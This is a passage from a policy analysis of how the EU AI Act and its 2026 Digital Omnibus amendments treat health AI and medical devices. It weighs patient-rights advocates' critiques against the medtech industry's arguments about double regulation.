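Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot also warn that the Act does not apply to health AI used for national security, such as screening for biological threats. In Osborne Clarke's version of the Act, Article 2(3) limits this exemption to systems that serve *exclusively* military, defence or national security purposes. A public health institute that used the same software for ordinary outbreak monitoring could not rely on the exemption, although the Act imposes few duties on most such software.

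The research exemption could affect more patients. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot fear that AI in medical research and clinical trials may therefore escape the rules. A model that a university hospital builds only for one study could be exempt even if its output influences the participants' treatment. Commercial software used in a trial is less likely to be exempt, because its maker did not develop it solely for research.

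The separate exemption in Article 2(8) for research before sale does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a company that tries out a future product on patients cannot rely on it either. Other EU law still applies to research that the AI Act exempts, so trial participants lose only some of their protection.

### Do patients' rights belong in product law?

A defender of the Act could reply to van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot that it is the wrong place for patients' rights, because it regulates products on the EU market, while member states are mainly responsible for organising and delivering healthcare. By van Kolfschooten's own account, every member state already recognises rights to access to care, privacy, information, autonomy and an effective remedy. The legislators took a similar view in Recital 170, which states that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for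 people whose rights are adversely affected by the use of AI. If a hospital has to tell patients about the tools it uses, national law on medical treatment seems the natural place for that duty.

This is a good argument against putting a full catalogue of patients' rights into the AI Act, but it does not justify the gaps in the rights the Act does contain. Legislators gave emergency patients and benefit applicants a right to an explanation, although they too can rely on national law, and it is hard to see why product law should not do the same for patients whose scans are analysed with AI. National rights are also of little use to patients who do not know that AI was involved. Van Kolfschooten adds that those who do know may be unable to prove that it caused their injury, or to see the training data that would show whether people like them were missing.

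The strongest case for change is to extend the duty to inform to medical devices, which legislators could do with a short amendment to Article 26(11). The extension would need some limit, perhaps to systems that influence diagnosis or treatment, because patients would soon ignore notices about every machine that uses AI. Ploug and colleagues want to go much further. In a commentary described in the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination*, they call for rights to an explanation, to give or withdraw consent, and to a second opinion.

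In June 2025, van Kolfschooten continued the criticism with Nicole Gross and Alice Beck in a one-page letter to the *BMJ*, *Why the EU AI Act falls short on preserving what matters in health* (Gross, van Kolfschooten and Beck, 2025). Her main answer, however, is a separate EU charter of digital patients' rights, proposed in an article in the journal *Digital Society* that the University of Amsterdam announced in early 2025. The charter would bring together existing rights and add five: the right to refuse automated medical decision-making, and rights to meaningful human contact, mental privacy, digital health literacy and access to new healthcare technologies. The right to refuse would go further than Article 22 of the GDPR, because in certain circumstances it would also cover decisions that a doctor takes with the help of AI, and the patient would keep access to a less automated alternative.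 Van Kolfschooten accepts that a charter alone would not change medical practice. It would also face the limits on EU power that the Act's defenders point to, since the EU cannot use its market powers for a law whose only aim is to protect health.

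## What did they recommend, and what has happened since?

Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot end their *Health Policy* article with three recommendations to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps to enforce the Act, and to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit. They want the two bodies to use guidelines, codes of conduct and harmonised standards to:

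- define the Act's key concepts and specify its exemptions with health protection in mind;
- specify the fundamental rights impact assessment and explicitly extend it to all uses in healthcare;
- encourage developers, health professionals, patients and regulators to write guidelines and standards for health AI together, so that no health AI goes unmonitored.

In their fact sheet of April 2024, they had also called for the registration of all high-risk health AI.

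### What guidance can deliver

Guidelines can explain a law but cannot add duties to it, so the two bodies could meet some of these requests, while others required an amendment.

The Commission could define most of the concepts through guidance, such as what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means for software that reads scans, or which patients count as vulnerable. So far, official guidance relevant to health has mainly dealt with which systems are high-risk and how the Act fits with device law. Guidelines could also clarify when a hospital develops a model "solely" for research, but only legislators can narrow the research exemption. They amended Article 2 in 2026 but left the exemptions for research and national security unchanged.

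The AI Office could grant only part of the request about the impact assessment. It must provide a template for the assessment, and could use it to ask hospitals whether the risks they list are acceptable. It cannot extend the assessment to all of healthcare, because Article 27 applies only to listed uses and certain deployers. Van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot asked the wrong bodies for that extension. Legislators could have made it in 2026 but did not. The duty to complete an assessment now starts in December 2027, so the Act has not yet required any hospital to do so.

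Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standardisation organisations write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The standards are late, and in the recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, legislators give the delay as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. They also want the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and the product laws together. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must publish guidelines on how makers of regulated products, including medical devices, can comply with the Act without doing the same work twice.

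The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The 2024 Act had provided for a binding template. The guidance is the closest the EU has come to the monitoring that van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot asked for, but it leaves out the low-risk systems they worried about most. For low-risk systems such as a wellbeing chatbot or a care-home sensor, the AI Office can only encourage a voluntary code of conduct.

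Registering all high-risk health AI would also need an amendment, because Article 49 covers only listed uses. The 2026 changes instead loosened the registration rules slightly. A provider that considers its listed system exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it, but with less information.

### An older argument with the medtech industry

All these requests assumed that medical devices would stay under the Act's high-risk rules. That became uncertain in late 2025, because makers of medical technology ("medtech") had long objected to following two laws at once.

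In a post on Health Action International's website, van Kolfschooten, van Oirschot and Nicastro had already replied to five claims that they attribute to the industry. Claudia Nicastro was a research intern at HAI. The post is undated, but it treats the Act as a proposal. Since van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot first wrote about the Act together in June 2022, it probably appeared between then and early 2024. The claims and replies are roughly these:

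- *The MDR protects fundamental rights well enough.* The MDR focuses on quality and safety, has no specific provisions on AI, and does not explicitly aim to protect fundamental rights.
- *More regulation delays lifesaving devices.* A device can save lives only if it works. Medicines face far stricter rules than devices, although medical AI may pose similar risks.
- *Health and wellbeing apps do not threaten fundamental rights.* An app for post-traumatic stress may give vulnerable people bad advice, or pass their data to advertisers.
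- *Patient safety matters more than privacy.* Patients who know that someone is monitoring them tend to hide their real condition.
- *Rules that favour innovation lead to good care.* Good care depends on protecting fundamental rights, including the right to health.

Only the first two claims come with quotations from the industry, both from its trade association MedTech Europe. The three authors describe the claim about wellbeing apps as an assumption behind the Act, so it is a poor example of an industry myth. Their reply on delays is also incomplete. If extra paperwork delays a device that works well from reaching hospitals by a year, some patients are worse off, even if the requirements are sensible.

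### Two proposals that pointed in different directions

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The proposal kept medical devices under the high-risk rules but postponed those rules until standards and other support were available. Under this original proposal, the rules would have started to apply at most six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that the support was ready, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

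Less than a month later, on 16 December, the European Commission published its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025), which would revise the MDR and IVDR and also amend the AI Act. It would move both device regulations from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. In *Simplification or Back to Square One?*, published by the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, Sofia Palmieri and Henrik Nolte write that the Commission's digital department led the Omnibus and its health department led the device revision.

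The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A. Under Article 2(2), little of the Act applies to high-risk products in Section B beyond the classification rule, some provisions on testing and the final articles. The Commission could later write similar requirements into device law, but it had not proposed any when Palmieri and Nolte wrote.

After the move, hospitals would no longer have to follow Article 26 when they use an AI device, and patients would lose the right to complain under Article 85. Class I apps would keep their transparency and AI literacy duties, because Article 2(2) removes duties only for high-risk products. Read literally, the Act would then impose more duties on the maker of a simple class I chatbot than on a company whose software diagnoses cancer, although that company would still have to comply with the MDR.

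### The brief of March 2026

In Parliament, the committees on the internal market and on civil liberties wanted to use the Omnibus to move every product law in Section A to Section B. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, a two-page brief of 24 March 2026, urges MEPs to reject amendments 31(a) and 31(b), which would do this. Van Kolfschooten wrote it with Barry Solaiman of Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics and Daria Onitiu of the Hasso Plattner Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute. Van Oirschot was not an author.

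They argue that patients need safeguards now because AI already influences diagnosis and treatment. They say that copying the Act's requirements into device law would make those requirements depend on later acts and standards with no guaranteed date or content. They are right about that uncertainty, but rejecting the amendments would not have protected patients immediately, because the Commission, Parliament and the Council all wanted to postpone the high-risk rules.

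They also argue that device law does not fully address the risks of AI, such as biased training data and unequal results between groups of patients. Palmieri and Nolte point out that an official document, MDCG 2025-6, acknowledges that the device regulations do not explicitly address risks specific to AI.

The argument about hospitals is probably the strongest. Many risks arise when health professionals use a system, yet the MDR mainly regulates manufacturers. Without the AI Act, hospitals would have no comparable duties to monitor AI devices and assign trained staff to oversee them. The brief cites the Standing Committee of European Doctors, which warned in February that doctors would lack support if legislators removed deployers' obligations and the AI literacy duty.

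Van Kolfschooten, Solaiman and Onitiu expect the amendments to fragment the rules instead of simplifying them, because each sector would have to reintroduce safeguards in its own way. They add that legal uncertainty could slow the adoption of AI. Palmieri and Nolte give a plausible reason for this prediction. Companies could face costly redesigns if the Commission later reintroduced requirements, and those that had already invested in reducing bias might have to compete with products that do only the minimum.

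The European Parliament (2026) adopted its amendments on 26 March, two days after the brief. They included the move to Section B, which the brief had opposed.

### The industry's case

Olbrechts (2026), in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, argues for Parliament's position on behalf of MedTech Europe. A company that sells AI software for detecting cancer in tissue samples must already show that the software is clinically valid and monitor it after sale. Olbrechts argues that a separate assessment of the AI would repeat this work without making patients safer. Olbrechts applies the same argument to a glucose monitor that uses AI, because the risk to the patient comes from the device as a whole. On this view, the specialists who already assess the device should also assess its AI, and all the Act's main safeguards would remain as part of device law.

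The industry also objects to the cost. According to *AI omnibus* (2026) by DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for digital companies, avoiding a double assessment saves a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. DIGITALEUROPE adds that 95% of European medtech companies are small or medium-sized firms or innovative scale-ups. However, the €600,000 is an upper limit for manufacturers in general, and DIGITALEUROPE derives it from a report on AI standards, so it is a weak guide to what an average medical device company would pay.

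Too few people are also available to do the checks. Olbrechts notes that not all notified bodies have the expertise to assess AI, and calls for investment in their capacity. Van Oirschot and Ooms raised a similar concern in 2022, so the two sides agree on this problem.

Of the industry's arguments, delayed access matters most for patients. DIGITALEUROPE says companies no longer choose the EU first when they launch new devices and that the AI Act will make this worse. Writing for Parliament's research service, Amand-Eeckhout (2026) reports in *Medical devices* that the Commission's own evaluation of the device rules found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices. The AI Act's high-risk rules have not started to apply, so they cannot have caused these delays, but the evaluation does suggest that the system has little capacity for extra work.

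The complaint about double assessment is somewhat overstated. The 2024 Act already combines the two checks, and manufacturers can integrate much of the documentation. The Act does add requirements, for example on training data. If the move to device law kept all of these, as Olbrechts promises, companies would save less than the industry suggests. Patients would lose protection if it dropped some.

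Olbrechts concedes that relying on future acts and standards could leave a period when neither set of rules clearly applies, and wants the Commission to write the AI requirements into Annex I of the MDR quickly and with fixed dates. That would address HAI's objection about timing but not its objection about hospitals, because Annex I sets requirements for devices and not for the people who use them.

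### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026 that kept medical devices in Section A. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes this to the Council, which had wanted to keep both sets of rules. It also says industrial AI received an exemption after pressure from Germany. There is no evidence that HAI's brief influenced the Council.

| Position | What would happen to AI medical devices |
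|---|---|
| Commission, November 2025 | Stay under the high-risk rules, which start once support is ready |
| Commission, December 2025 | Move to Section B |
| Parliament, March 2026 | Move to Section B, with all other products in Section A |
| Council, before the deal | Stay under both sets of rules |
| Final Omnibus, July 2026 | Stay under the high-risk rules, which start on 2 August 2028 |

Only machinery moved to Section B. The high-risk rules for listed uses, such as emergency triage, start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The rules for AI medical devices and other products are delayed by one year.

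Some devices will remain outside the rules for longer. If a company has sold at least one unit of a model before the rules start, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. A scan reader that goes on sale in early 2028 could therefore remain in use in private clinics for years without meeting the Act's data requirements. Frequent software updates may shorten this period, but the exemption also gives companies a reason to avoid major improvements.

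The narrower definition of a "safety component" probably matters less in health. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Functions that only add convenience or improve performance do not count. Diagnostic software is usually itself a medical device, so it can be high-risk without being a safety component. The change is more relevant to hardware, such as a scanner with an AI feature that only saves electricity.

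The industry did get a way to reduce overlap. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit some of the Act's requirements for a product if another EU law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. It must adopt the necessary delegated acts by 2 August 2027. The Council of the EU's press release on the final vote, *Artificial Intelligence*, calls them implementing acts, but the regulation provides for delegated acts, which Parliament or the Council can block.

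The power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include risk management, data governance and human oversight. It does not cover the duties of hospitals in Article 26, the part of the Act that HAI's brief defended most convincingly. The Commission may find it easy to argue that the MDR's rules on risk management are equivalent. It will be harder to argue this for training data, where MDCG has acknowledged a gap in device law.

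To ease the shortage of assessors, the Omnibus lets bodies already authorised under the MDR assess high-risk AI under certain conditions for 18 months from 27 July 2026. It also allows a single application where device law has such a procedure. But that period ends in January 2028, about six months before the AI Act's rules for devices start, so these bodies will still need a designation under the Act.

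The AI literacy duty remains in a weaker form. It matters for health because it is one of the few duties that apply to low-risk systems. The Commission had proposed abolishing it for companies and other organisations and having governments only encourage training. According to Cuatrecasas, the final wording largely follows Parliament's compromise. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff in developing AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A care home that offers staff a short course on its wandering detector might comply even if some of them still do not know when the sensor is likely to fail.

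A less noticed change to the Act could help with van Kolfschooten and van Oirschot's concern about bias. Deployers may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to strict safeguards. Previously, the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. A hospital could use such data to check whether a skin-lesion classifier works less well for some of its patients, but the new provision does not require it to.

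### The dispute moves to the device rules

The Omnibus left the matter unsettled, because the Commission's December 2025 proposal is still before Parliament and the Council. Two days before the May deal, MedTech Europe (2026) backed the proposal's overall direction but asked for changes. After the deal, it called the revision the critical means of solving the problems the Omnibus had left open.

Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The full Parliament has yet to vote. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the vote would take place in December, although a paper by the Council of the European Union from earlier in the year gave early 2027 as the target. Health ministers have discussed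 a progress report, and Ireland promised to advance the file quickly during its Council presidency, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council continues work on simplifying rules on medical devices*. After Parliament votes, it must agree on a common text with the Council.

The committee's position on AI devices is not entirely clear. On the day of the vote, TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. The warning suggests that the committee supports at least some exemption. The association has an interest here, since its members include notified bodies that earn money from such checks.

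If legislators adopt the Commission's plan before August 2028, AI medical devices could leave the high-risk regime before its requirements apply to them. The Council resisted the same move in the Omnibus and may do so again, but this time it would be negotiating a reform meant mainly to reduce the burden on device makers.

Even if AI devices stay in Section A, other parts of the revision could affect them. Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* lists looser classification rules for certain devices and an end to fixed five-year recertification among the changes. If the new rules moved some diagnostic software from class IIa to class I, that software would normally stop being high-risk under the AI Act. Ending fixed recertification could matter for AI whose accuracy declines as patients and clinical practice change, because a notified body would no longer have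 a set date to reassess it.
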